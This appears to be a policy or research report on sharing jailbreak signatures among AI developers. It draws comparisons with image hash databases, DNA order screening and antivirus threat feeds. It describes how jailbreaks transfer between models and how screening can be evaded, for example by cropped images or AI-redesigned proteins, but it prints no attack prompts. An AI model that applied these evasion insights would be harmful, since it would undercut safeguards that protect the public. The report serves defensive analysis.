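In the hours or days before a new classifier is ready, Birch could at least use signatures to block unchanged copies of known jailbreaks. How much that helps depends on how well Birch has already protected its model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a fixed set of jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. Three of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. But the share rose by about 21 percentage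 points in a small group of systems that the benchmark labels "Accessible", so known jailbreaks remain a problem for some developers.

Signatures also work less well against attacks on the strongest filters. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran, people who had already got answers to seven of eight chemical-weapons questions needed at least three more hours to get the last one. They could not just paste the same wrapper in front of a new question, so a signature would have had less repeated text to match.

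Information about accounts could help with attackers who keep rewriting, but none of these experiments measured how many attacks it would stop.

Even with better sharing, somebody has to catch the first jailbreak before developers can retrain on it, and by then it may have worked. Peng and colleagues therefore thought their method was suited to harms that take many exchanges, where a developer can step in partway, but inadequate by itself where a single answer could do serious damage.

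## Matching dangerous outputs: images, video, biological sequences and free text

Alder could also make signatures from its model's answers instead of from attackers' prompts. An output signature is useful only if the same output, or a close match, appears again. Harmful photos and videos often reappear because people copy and repost them, and companies have shared hashes of them for years, but most text from a language model appears only once.

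### How a perceptual hash works

Exact hashes are a poor way to recognise photos because websites shrink and recompress the pictures people upload. A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. The computer scientist Hany Farid helped Microsoft develop the best-known one, PhotoDNA, from 2009. In *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Farid describes the technique as a way to limit the redistribution of harmful material, which means it applies to material that somebody has already found.

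Microsoft has not published the whole algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, worked out the likely steps from public information:

1. The software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the small picture into 36 blocks, in six rows of six. Each block is 6 pixels wide and 6 pixels high, and overlaps its neighbours by 2 pixels.
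3. In each block, it adds up how much the picture gets lighter from left to right and how much it gets darker, then does the same from top to bottom. This gives four numbers between 0 and 255, and the software records anything larger as 255.
4. It puts the four numbers from all 36 blocks in a row. These 144 numbers are the hash.

In a photo of a white lighthouse against a dark sky, blocks on the tower's left edge get a high number for becoming lighter from left to right, blocks on its right edge get a high number for becoming darker, and blocks of empty sky get numbers close to zero. A smaller or more compressed copy has the same edges in the same places, so its hash hardly changes.

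To compare two pictures, the software usually calculates the distance between their hashes, a and b:

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²)

If all 144 numbers differ by 10, the distance is 10 × √144, or 120. The pictures match if the distance is below a threshold, which each user of PhotoDNA must choose. Steinebach recommends 150 to 175, but says a service checking billions of pictures against a large list might need a lower threshold.

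Steinebach tested this on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses. With the threshold at 150, PhotoDNA recognised 98.7% of heavily compressed copies, but only about 16% of copies with a thin strip cropped from two sides. Cropping reduces recognition more because it shifts the whole picture, so edges fall into different blocks. With the threshold raised to 225, PhotoDNA recognised 96% of the cropped copies, but it also began to match different photos with each other.

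The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has claimed that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of copies. Steinebach's results make that believable for compressed copies but not for cropped ones. Researchers have also deliberately altered images so that perceptual hashes no longer match them, according to *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

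### How companies share hashes of images and video

Before companies can match a picture, someone has to look at it and decide that it belongs on a list. For child sexual abuse material, NCMEC does much of this work in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does it in Britain. Companies then compare their users' uploads with hashes of the listed pictures, so they never need copies of the pictures themselves.

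The Tech Coalition is an alliance of 60 technology companies against child abuse online, and OpenAI has a seat on its board. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* states that 37 of the 57 members that answered its survey used PhotoDNA. Many checked several lists: 22 used the IWF's, 18 used one from the non-profit group Thorn, and 8 used one from Project Arachnid, a Canadian programme.

Video hashes have been harder to share because companies use different formats and, as with embeddings from different encoders, nobody can convert a hash from one format to another. A company could therefore have a list of hashes of known videos and be unable to match any of them. NCMEC, Meta, Google and Thorn set up a project to make the formats work with NCMEC's database. By the end of 2025, the project had hashed more than 784,000 videos, 435,000 of them that year.

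StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, works without a central reviewer. An adult who fears that someone will spread an intimate photo of them can hash it on their own phone. Only the hash goes to the participating platforms, which decide what to do if a matching picture appears. This suits victims who do not want to show the photo to anyone, but the platforms have to trust the hash without having seen the original.

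Companies share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes how its database works. One member finds a terrorist video, makes a hash and adds it to the database if the video meets the forum's criteria. Another member's software checks each upload against the database and sends matches to a human reviewer, who decides what to do under that company's own rules. Adding a hash never automatically removes anything from another member's service.

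At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes, around 123,500 more than a year earlier. About 92% had a label describing the behaviour. Of these labels, roughly three quarters were for glorifying terrorist acts and 16% for graphic violence. Only about 6% were for recruitment and instruction, the category closest to the dangerous outputs that worry AI developers.

GIFCT had 39 members by then. Seven had joined during the year, including Anthropic, while X, one of the four founders, had left to concentrate on its own safety work. Members do not necessarily match hashes. Anthropic is not on GIFCT's list of members that have connected to the database or are doing so. Most of the listed members, such as YouTube, Discord and Dropbox, host material that users upload.

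At the end of 2024, GIFCT counted 2.3 million hashes in its database for about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, or between five and six per item. One likely reason is that members add their own hashes of slightly different copies of the same picture. Members may also hash one file in several formats so that companies with different software can match it.

The number of distinct items was still about 408,000 a year later, despite the 123,500 extra hashes. Members therefore seem to have spent much of 2025 adding hashes for more copies of known material, although deletions could have offset some new items in the count. Members sometimes delete a hash because they no longer have the original and cannot check it.

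Nearly all of the distinct items in GIFCT's database are images (329,000) or videos (79,000). Only about 200 are texts, taken from PDF files such as attackers' manifestos. This is partly because the database began with images and videos. But the texts it does include are finished documents that people share unchanged, unlike most chatbot outputs.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then someone had put a copy on a file-sharing site and posted a link on the message board 8chan.

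Facebook hashed the original video and began to block copies. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reports that the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and stopped more than 1.2 million of them at upload. That is about 80% of the copies Facebook found. The share of all copies it stopped was probably somewhat lower, because it could not count the ones it missed.

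*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) explains why the other 300,000 got through. Some people worked together to edit the video so that Facebook would not recognise it. Many others changed it by accident, for example by filming a television or recording a computer screen, and websites recut it into new formats. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State had been easier to match because fewer people reshared it and television channels did not rebroadcast it.

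Facebook also began to match the audio, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed too much to recognise. Antivirus firms had caught polymorphic viruses in a similar way, by searching for the part that every copy shared.

Hashes were still very useful because the 800 versions were repeated so often. The 1.5 million removals average nearly 1,900 copies per version, although a few popular versions probably accounted for most of them. Facebook shared more than 800 versions through GIFCT's database, so other companies could block them without having to find each one themselves. At the end of 2025 the database had 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label, so members have evidently hashed many near-identical copies.

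Hashes could not have stopped the original broadcast, because no earlier copy existed. Facebook's classifiers did not detect it either. Rosen attributes this to a lack of similar videos to train on and the difficulty of telling a real shooting from a video game. A shared database of dangerous outputs would also miss material that had no earlier copy.

### Which model outputs turn up again

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it rarely writes the same long answer twice. If it has a 90% chance of making the same choice as last time at each word, the chance that it repeats a 200-word answer exactly is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Removing the randomness would help only if users also sent identical prompts.

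Similarity hashes do not solve this. Alder's assistant might tell one user that "the gardener killed her with the brass lamp" and another that "it was the gardener, who struck her with a lamp". Both give away the ending, but they share no three-word sequence, so MinHash would estimate their overlap as zero.

An embedding would probably match the two sentences, but it might also match a review of the novel or a student's essay about it. Similarly, an embedding of a dangerous chemistry answer could lie close to those of textbook pages and safety advice on the same subject. A classifier should be used to pick out the dangerous answers, preferably one that also takes the prompt as input.

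Text does recur when a model reproduces an existing document. If a user gets a model to recite a terrorist manual, the answer will share long passages with the original, and a similarity hash of those passages could catch it. The same applies to malicious code that a model copies from a published program, but not to code it writes from scratch.

Many models accept uploaded pictures, and their developers can check these against existing hash lists, as social networks do. A picture that a model has just generated is not on any list. Once a user posts it, however, other people can copy it, and platforms can match the copies. A hash of a generated picture is therefore likely to help social networks more than other AI developers, whose models will almost never produce that exact picture.

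Companies that look for abusive images have added classifiers for this reason. The number of Tech Coalition members using image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, more than the number using PhotoDNA. AI companies in the coalition also helped write a standard form for reporting AI-generated abuse material to NCMEC, with space for the prompt and the output. If NCMEC confirms that a reported image is illegal, other companies could match it like any other known image.

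When the material keeps changing, the people behind it may be easier to recognise. Through the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, companies share information about accounts and behaviour across services. In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million such signals, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts. These signals can also help where there are no images to match, as with payments. In one case, Meta shared signals from a police investigation, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 Cash App accounts that it suspected of buying or selling abuse material.

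Some dangerous information has a fixed form even in newly written text. A model can describe a chemical in many ways, but its structure stays the same. Chemists have standard notations that turn a structure into a line of text, and a computer can hash that line. Birch could then recognise a listed compound however the model wrote the sentence around it. But the match would not distinguish instructions for making the compound from advice on treating someone exposed to it. An exact hash would also miss a slightly different compound with the same effect, and instructions that never give a structure.

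### Screening DNA orders

Genetic sequences also have a fixed form. Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it by sending its sequence to a company, and DNA companies already check these sequences against shared lists. Since AI tools can now write such sequences, this screening is the closest existing case to a signature database for dangerous AI outputs.

Before making DNA to order, a company compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that screening software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so the protein comparison has much the same purpose as normalising a prompt before hashing it. Orders that resemble a listed sequence closely enough get further review. Companies also check who the customer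 is and whether the stated research makes sense.

Governments list the pathogens and toxins they control but do not supply their sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, therefore maintains a shared sequence database. In 2025 the consortium spun out a separate group to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should catch. DNA companies compete with one another, as AI developers do, but they have reason to agree on this list because a customer turned away by one could try another.

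This approach is weak because it can only catch harmful sequences that resemble something on the list. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening tools could not reliably detect harmful proteins that freely available AI software had redesigned. Particle.news' *Microsoft-Led Study Exposes AI Biosecurity Gap as Patches Lift Detection to 97%* reports that the test covered about 75,000 variants of 72 proteins. The team worked only with computer predictions and made none of the proteins.

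Microsoft then worked confidentially with DNA companies and screening software makers for ten months before publishing. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, DNA companies around the world received the resulting patch. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the patches updated the threat lists and adjusted the software. The patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous variants. Three of the four providers in the study deployed the update, according to Particle.news.

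The makers of the tools changed how the software compared sequences, rather than just adding each new variant to a list, so it could recognise other redesigned proteins too.

The 97% figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences, including pieces from more than 1,000 harmless proteins. Two tools performed well on pieces as short as 50 letters of DNA, although the 2024 US screening framework initially asked for screening only down to 200 letters. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

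The follow-up also found that detection declined as the redesigned pieces became less similar to the natural ones. Software that could design working proteins that barely resemble known ones would therefore make these screening tools ineffective. Wittmann and colleagues thought that current design software largely couldn't do this. They cited laboratory tests with harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools studied might not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated screening while keeping it working.

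A harmful protein is in this respect much harder to vary than harmful instructions, which a model can reword completely without making them less useful. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that physical and chemical constraints on working proteins should also let software learn to predict what a sequence does. Such software could flag a dangerous protein unlike any on the list, and would be the equivalent of the behaviour monitoring that antivirus firms added to their signatures. However, Wittmann and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no such system was ready for use.

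Most screening still relies on lists. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have all proposed guidance or legislation on DNA orders, and *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises them for concentrating on known pathogens. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free system that keeps orders private. The paper predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years but gradually become less effective as protein design improves.

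AI developers could run the same kind of check on their models' outputs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends screening both prompts and generated sequences, by function as well as by similarity. A developer's check would partly duplicate the DNA company's. It would add most where a user has a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, because no DNA company sees those sequences.

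But a developer should be slower than a DNA company to treat a match as a threat. Vaccine researchers and students have good reasons to ask a model about a dangerous sequence, and asking about one is much less alarming than ordering it. The developer may also know only the user's email address and payment card. After a match, it could ask for proof of who the user is and where they work, as a DNA company would, before letting the model continue.

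### Where output signatures would help

How useful a signature is depends on how often the output returns and how much someone can change it without spoiling it. On the evidence from other industries, these are the likeliest uses:

| Output | Usable signature | Likely value to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known illegal picture, uploaded or reproduced | Perceptual hash | High, and large lists already exist |
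| Known video | Perceptual hash, with audio matching | High for plain copies, lower for re-recorded ones |
| Newly generated picture or video | Perceptual hash, once someone has found it | Low, though useful to platforms where copies spread |
| DNA or protein sequence | Similarity search against a shared list | High for known threats and close variants, but likely to fall as design software improves |
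| Chemical structure | Hash of its standard notation | Moderate, since it identifies the compound but not the purpose |
| Passage from a known document | Similarity hash of the text | Moderate, if the model reproduces it closely |
| Malicious code | Signature for the malware family | Moderate for copied code, low for new code |
| Freshly written instructions | Embedding | Low, and a classifier would usually work better |

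## What pooling adds to each company's own defences

How much Birch gains from a pool depends on how many attacks other companies have already recorded that Birch's own defences would miss.

### Calculating the gain

The number of extra attacks that a pool stops at one company is roughly

extra attacks stopped = N × s × m × (1 − c)

N is the number of jailbreak attempts the company faces, and s is the share of them that use a jailbreak another member has already recorded, in an entry that arrives in time. The match rate, m, is the share of those attempts that the company recognises from the entry. c is the share that its own defences would stop anyway, including attempts that fail because the model refuses.

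Suppose people make 10,000 attempts on Birch's assistant in a month, and 20% of them use jailbreaks that other members have already shared. That is 2,000 attempts, of which Birch recognises half. Its own defences would have stopped 90% of those 1,000, so pooling stops 100 more. These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with each of them:

| Case | s | m | c | Extra attacks stopped |
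|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100 |
| Few entries arrive in time | 5% | 50% | 90% | 25 |
| Signatures match only exact copies | 20% | 10% | 90% | 20 |
| Classifier retrained on full examples | 20% | 90% | 90% | 180 |
| Strong defences | 20% | 50% | 99% | 10 |
| Weak defences | 20% | 50% | 50% | 500 |

A match rate of 90% is plausible only with full examples, as in the Rapid Response experiment. If s is 20% and m is 50%, pooling stops a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, however good the company's own defences are. That is 10 of the 100 attacks that would get through at a strongly defended company, or 500 of the 5,000 at a weakly defended one.

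Real models differ by even more than this. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers' success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, the same pool would stop about 3 extra attacks per 10,000 attempts on the first model and 114 on the second. Contestants were trying to win prizes, though, so ordinary users' attempts probably succeed less often.

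The formula assumes, probably wrongly, that Birch's defences work as well against attacks in the pool as against all others. The actual gain could be smaller or larger. If the pool mostly contains famous jailbreaks, Birch may already stop 98% of them, and the gain in the starting example falls from 100 to 20. But a jailbreak may be in the pool because it got past Alder's classifier. If Birch's classifier is similar and stops only 60% of such attacks, the gain rises to 400.

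The formula also counts attempts, not attackers, who can try again.

### Jailbreaks that work at several companies

An entry from Alder is useful to Birch only if the jailbreak also works on Birch's model. Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked with almost identical wording at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. One worked at eight companies and the other at seven. Since the wording hardly changed, even a fairly narrow signature from one company could have detected the same jailbreak at the others.

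A warning through a shared database would also have arrived sooner. The CERT Coordination Center notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, about its Grok model, on 8 April, 33 days after the first group.

Researchers have since measured how often a jailbreak made for one model works on another. The results vary widely:

- *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks built on a small open model succeeded 20.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and considerably more often against several open models.
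- *SoK* (2026), a survey that compared many attacks, found that the one that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on other models.
- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found high success rates when moving attacks from an open model to closed frontier models, but attacks found on smaller open models did much less well against the largest open one.

These studies measure whether a jailbreak would work at a second company, but s depends on how often people try it there, which the studies do not measure.

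*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 models trained on 25 data recipes. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model were tried on another. Models trained on different data were, on average, about 92% as vulnerable to those prompts as the first model. Much of the agreement came from the wrapper and the harmful request. With the effects of both removed, the correlation between two such models was only 0.365. A wrapper that works on Alder's models will therefore probably work on Birch's, but the particular prompts that succeed will partly differ. Alder should share a signature of the wrapper, since a signature of one successful prompt would cover much less. Two companies' models probably differ more than the models in this study, so 92% is probably too high for them.

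### Jailbreaks that anyone can find

For s to be high, people must also use the same jailbreaks at different companies. The best evidence on how jailbreaks spread is now three years old. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% shared only one, and 28 kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

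At first, people shared jailbreak prompts mainly on Reddit and Discord, but from September 2023 websites that collect prompts supplied over 75% of them. One of the most effective jailbreaks stayed online for more than 240 days. If its signature had taken a month to reach other companies, they would still have had it for more than 210 of those days.

About 71% of the jailbreaks in the collection worked less than a tenth of the time on a version of ChatGPT from November 2023. But Shen and colleagues found that small changes in wording raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to as much as 86%.

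Birch could collect public jailbreaks from the same websites without joining a pool, and many developers already seem to do something like this. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies block the ones that circulate widely. But not every company blocks them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

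Pooling adds most when a jailbreak has begun to spread and only some companies have noticed it. It adds less against the public jailbreaks most likely to turn up at several companies, because a careful company already blocks many of them. Companies that do not follow public sources still gain a good deal, even on jailbreaks that have been public for months. Private jailbreaks may never reach Birch, which also limits what pooling can add.

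### Overlap and delay in cyber threat feeds

No AI developer has published how many of the jailbreaks it catches have also appeared at other companies. Cybersecurity offers a rough comparison. Security firms and volunteers publish threat feeds, lists of items connected with attacks, such as internet addresses and hashes of malicious files.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of addresses and 8 of file hashes over nearly eight months. In four of the six address categories, including spam and malware, more than 97% of entries appeared in only one feed. The file-hash feeds barely overlapped either. Practically none of the 944,257 hashes in the largest feed appeared in any other.

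Li and colleagues also estimated how much the feeds missed. Some computers scan the internet for weaknesses, and researchers can observe them by monitoring a large block of unused addresses. Together, all the scanner feeds listed less than 2% of the 20.7 million scanners that appeared there, and about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the unused addresses.

Even expensive commercial threat intelligence leaves gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading providers in a market where such firms charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 groups of attackers that both providers said they tracked, the average overlap between their data was only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of entry. When both listed the same item, the slower provider listed it more than a month later on average. This delay is a rough figure because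 it is based on only 16 items that one provider listed first and 28 that the other did.

These providers were competitors that found the items separately, so the delay doesn't show that sharing failed. If they had pooled their lists, the slower one could have had each item about a month earlier. Long gaps between companies' discoveries are therefore a reason to share, provided the attack is still in use when the entry arrives.

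### Two readings of low overlap

Low overlap can mean that each member would add something new to a pool. It can also mean that there are too many attacks for any pool to contain more than a small part of them. A simple estimate shows that both can be true.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each recorded 1,000 different jailbreaks, and 30 are on both lists. Alder has then recorded 3% of the jailbreaks on Birch's list. If Alder's list is a fair sample of all jailbreaks in use, it contains about 3% of them, so there are about 33,000 in total. If four more companies join with lists like Alder's, the chance that at least one of Birch's five partners has recorded a given jailbreak is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Each partner adds nearly three percentage points because the lists overlap so little, but together the partners' lists still lack about 86% of the jailbreaks Birch will encounter.

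An entry that is new to the pool helps Birch only if somebody later tries that jailbreak on Birch's assistant, and low overlap suggests that this will seldom happen for most entries.

There are two reasons to expect a higher s for jailbreaks than for threat feeds. First, anyone can copy a jailbreak, whereas an attacker's internet address belongs to that attacker's own equipment. Second, the estimate counts each jailbreak once, however often people use it. If a few popular jailbreaks account for most attempts, s could be well above 14%. The FMF's six members could measure s by comparing their lists for the past year and counting attempts as well as entries.

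More members do not guarantee more coverage. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed a volunteer group of over 4,000 people who shared information about online threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly gathered entries from sources that the security industry already had. Existing systems already covered 58.4% of the web domains on its list when the group added them, but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. The group was most useful on the subject it had formed to cover, although such domains made up less than 4% of its list. An AI pool would likewise gain more from a member with unusual users, such as a company whose customers write in languages the others see little of, than from another copy of the public collections.

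### Sharing defences instead of signatures

Birch might gain more from copying Alder's defences than from receiving its signatures. In the formula, raising Birch's own detection from 50% to 90% stops 4,000 more of the 10,000 attempts, while joining the pool stops only 500 more.

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 supports this. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting public ones. The 67 blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

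| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If the random sample was representative, about six million of the possible combinations would work on Grok 4.5. A pool could add signatures for every working combination that FAR.AI found and still leave nearly all the others unblocked. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations without needing a signature for each. However, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against the strongest safeguards.

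*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defences against each class. It recommends defences including checking the model's reasoning before it answers, reading its internal activations, and filtering prompts and answers separately.

But developers have already published these methods, so the weaker companies have access to the basic information. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) also attributes better safeguards to engineering investment. Model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Within six months, the time some models could withstand attack rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

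Alder could still shorten that work by sharing full examples, tests or a text-only classifier, with signatures as a stopgap. None of this will help much if Birch is unwilling to spend money on safeguards or accept more refusals of harmless requests.

The gap may have narrowed since July. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third for security. F5, which sells security products, uses different tests from FAR.AI, so the two rankings are not directly comparable.

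### Attackers who go elsewhere

Attackers blocked at Birch can try another model. If Birch blocks 100 attacks and 60 of them then succeed at a company outside the pool, the pool has prevented at most 40 harmful acts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that safety depends heavily on the least secure powerful model that attackers can reach.

Many attackers could also download an open-weight model and run it where no signature database applies. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In *Security Stress Test*, attackers with little skill succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the area.

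An attacker who moves to another company's model may find it less capable, though, which matters most for the kinds of help that only the strongest models can give. Each new company also has a chance to notice the attacker, who may give up before finding a model that works. So pooling among the companies with the most capable models could reduce serious harm even if most people who want milder forbidden material find it elsewhere.

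Displacement also changes N. When Alder improves its defences, some of its attackers will move to Birch, so Birch needs signatures more as other companies improve. This gives Alder a good reason to want weaker companies in the pool, and the FMF plans to admit other developers. A pool of only well-defended companies would add little to their protection, and more attackers might move to companies outside it.

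### Members that take and do not give

The companies that gain most from a pool may contribute least. Alder catches many jailbreaks because it has good classifiers and pays people to report what those classifiers miss. Birch has weak detection, so it catches few, but it can use everything Alder finds. If Alder's spending gets it only 10 extra blocked attacks from the pool, it may stop contributing. A member that uses the pool's entries without contributing any is called a free-rider.

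Free-riding does less damage here than in many shared projects. Birch does not use up a signature by matching it, and every attack it blocks leaves attackers with one fewer company to target that way. Alder may therefore prefer that Birch join the pool and contribute nothing rather than stay out. The danger is that several capable companies all wait for others to contribute entries.

If the pool required each member to contribute a minimum number of entries, members could meet the requirement by submitting old public jailbreaks or thousands of tiny variants. The number of entries is also a poor guide to their value. Antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flagged only about 12% of the files in the largest feed that Li and colleagues studied, although the feed came from Facebook and some of the other files may have been threats aimed specifically at the company. *Sharing is Caring* (Chi, 2022) lists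 a 2017 paper by Al-Ibrahim and colleagues that proposes judging participation by the quality of what members share.

A better measure would be the number of attacks that a member's entries stopped at other companies and that those companies' own filters missed. Members would have to report their matches to the pool and check whether their own filters would have stopped the same attacks. A small company could then earn credit with one good entry. Birch could also contribute by testing Alder's signatures on its own traffic and reporting which ones flag harmless prompts.

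## False positives and how sharing spreads them

Every entry in a shared database can flag harmless prompts as well as attacks. Harmless prompts are so much more common that even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a large company receives 2 billion prompts a day, and one in a million, or 2,000, is a real attack. Its filter catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless prompts. The filter then produces 1,600 correct flags and about 20,000 false ones, so about 7% of its flags are correct.

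If p is the share of prompts that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Even if the filter caught every attack, only 9% of its flags would be correct, because the 20,000 false alarms would remain. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless prompt in 1.25 million.

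The type of signature matters a great deal here. These figures are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic:

| Signatures | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact hashes of long wrappers | 10% | 1 in 100 million | 200 | 20 | 91% |
| Embeddings, strict threshold | 40% | 1 in 1 million | 800 | 2,000 | 29% |
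| Embeddings, loose threshold | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 | 7% |
| Broad keyword rules | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.05% |

The 20 false flags in the first row would come from people quoting a listed wrapper, or from innocent text that somebody listed by mistake. A company could reasonably block all first-row matches automatically. If it did the same with loose embedding matches, it would block 12 or 13 harmless prompts for every attack.

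It could instead send matches for review. If one person can check 200 flags a day, reviewing the matches from the loose embeddings would take 108 people. A second automatic check would be cheaper. If it kept 95% of the real attacks and cleared 99% of the false alarms, 1,520 attacks and 200 harmless prompts would remain, and 88% of the flags would be correct. But the second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a harmless question about snake venom misleads both, it will still be flagged.

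If a single answer could do serious harm, the company could hold it until the second check finishes or let a weaker model reply.

### What pooling does to errors

False alarms add up as a database grows. Suppose the same company has 1,000 entries, and each wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 100 million. Together they cause about 20,000 false alarms a day. If five partners each contribute 1,000 entries of the same quality, the total rises to about 120,000. Even if the detection rate also rises from 80% to 90%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 7% to 1.5%. The total would be lower if many entries flagged the same harmless prompts. But members' lists may overlap very little, as threat feeds do, and then nearly every new entry adds new false alarms.

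Sharing signatures can also remove a user's way around a mistaken block. If only one developer wrongly blocks a prompt, the user can try another developer's model. Once the first developer shares the signature, the second may block the prompt too.

When one company copies a signature from another, both flag the same prompt, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag one harmless prompt in 1,000. If one prompt in a million is an attack, a prompt flagged by the first filter has a 0.08% chance of being one. If the second filter also flags it, and the filters make their errors independently, the chance rises to 39%. If the second filter is only matching an entry copied from the first, the chance stays at 0.08%. For real filters, the chance would usually fall between these two figures, because companies train them on similar data.

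### How antivirus firms copied one another

*On the way to better testing*, a Securelist post by the antivirus firm Kaspersky, describes two experiments on antivirus firms copying each other's verdicts. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it. Kaspersky repeated the experiment for journalists in early 2010 with 20 harmless files and added fake detections for ten of them. Ten days after the uploads, up to 14 other firms flagged those ten files.

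Copying probably does not explain every detection. Kaspersky acknowledged that some scanners may have flagged the files because of their own aggressive rules. WeLiveSecurity (2010), the blog of the rival firm ESET, noted that several firms had flagged only one or two of the files. It also said that at least two scanners flagged a trivial program made later with the same compiler settings. ESET wondered whether Kaspersky's fake detections had led firms to write rules against anything compiled with those settings. If so, the false entries also caused new false positives on files that nobody had listed.

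Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers with large collections of files often decided which ones were malicious by checking what other scanners reported. A firm whose product correctly did not flag a harmless file could then lose points for missing it. AI developers could create the same incentive if they scored one another's filters against the shared database. Researchers from both firms later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that tests should use smaller sets of files that someone has properly checked.

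The copying has continued. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) criticizes some firms for defending a false alarm by pointing out that other scanners flag the same file, a defense it reports seeing more often. Some products also share a detection engine. All seven of Bitdefender's false alarms in the test also appeared, with the same detection names, in Total Defense, G Data and VIPRE, so the four products' agreement was not independent evidence that those files were malicious.

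### Two updates that went wrong

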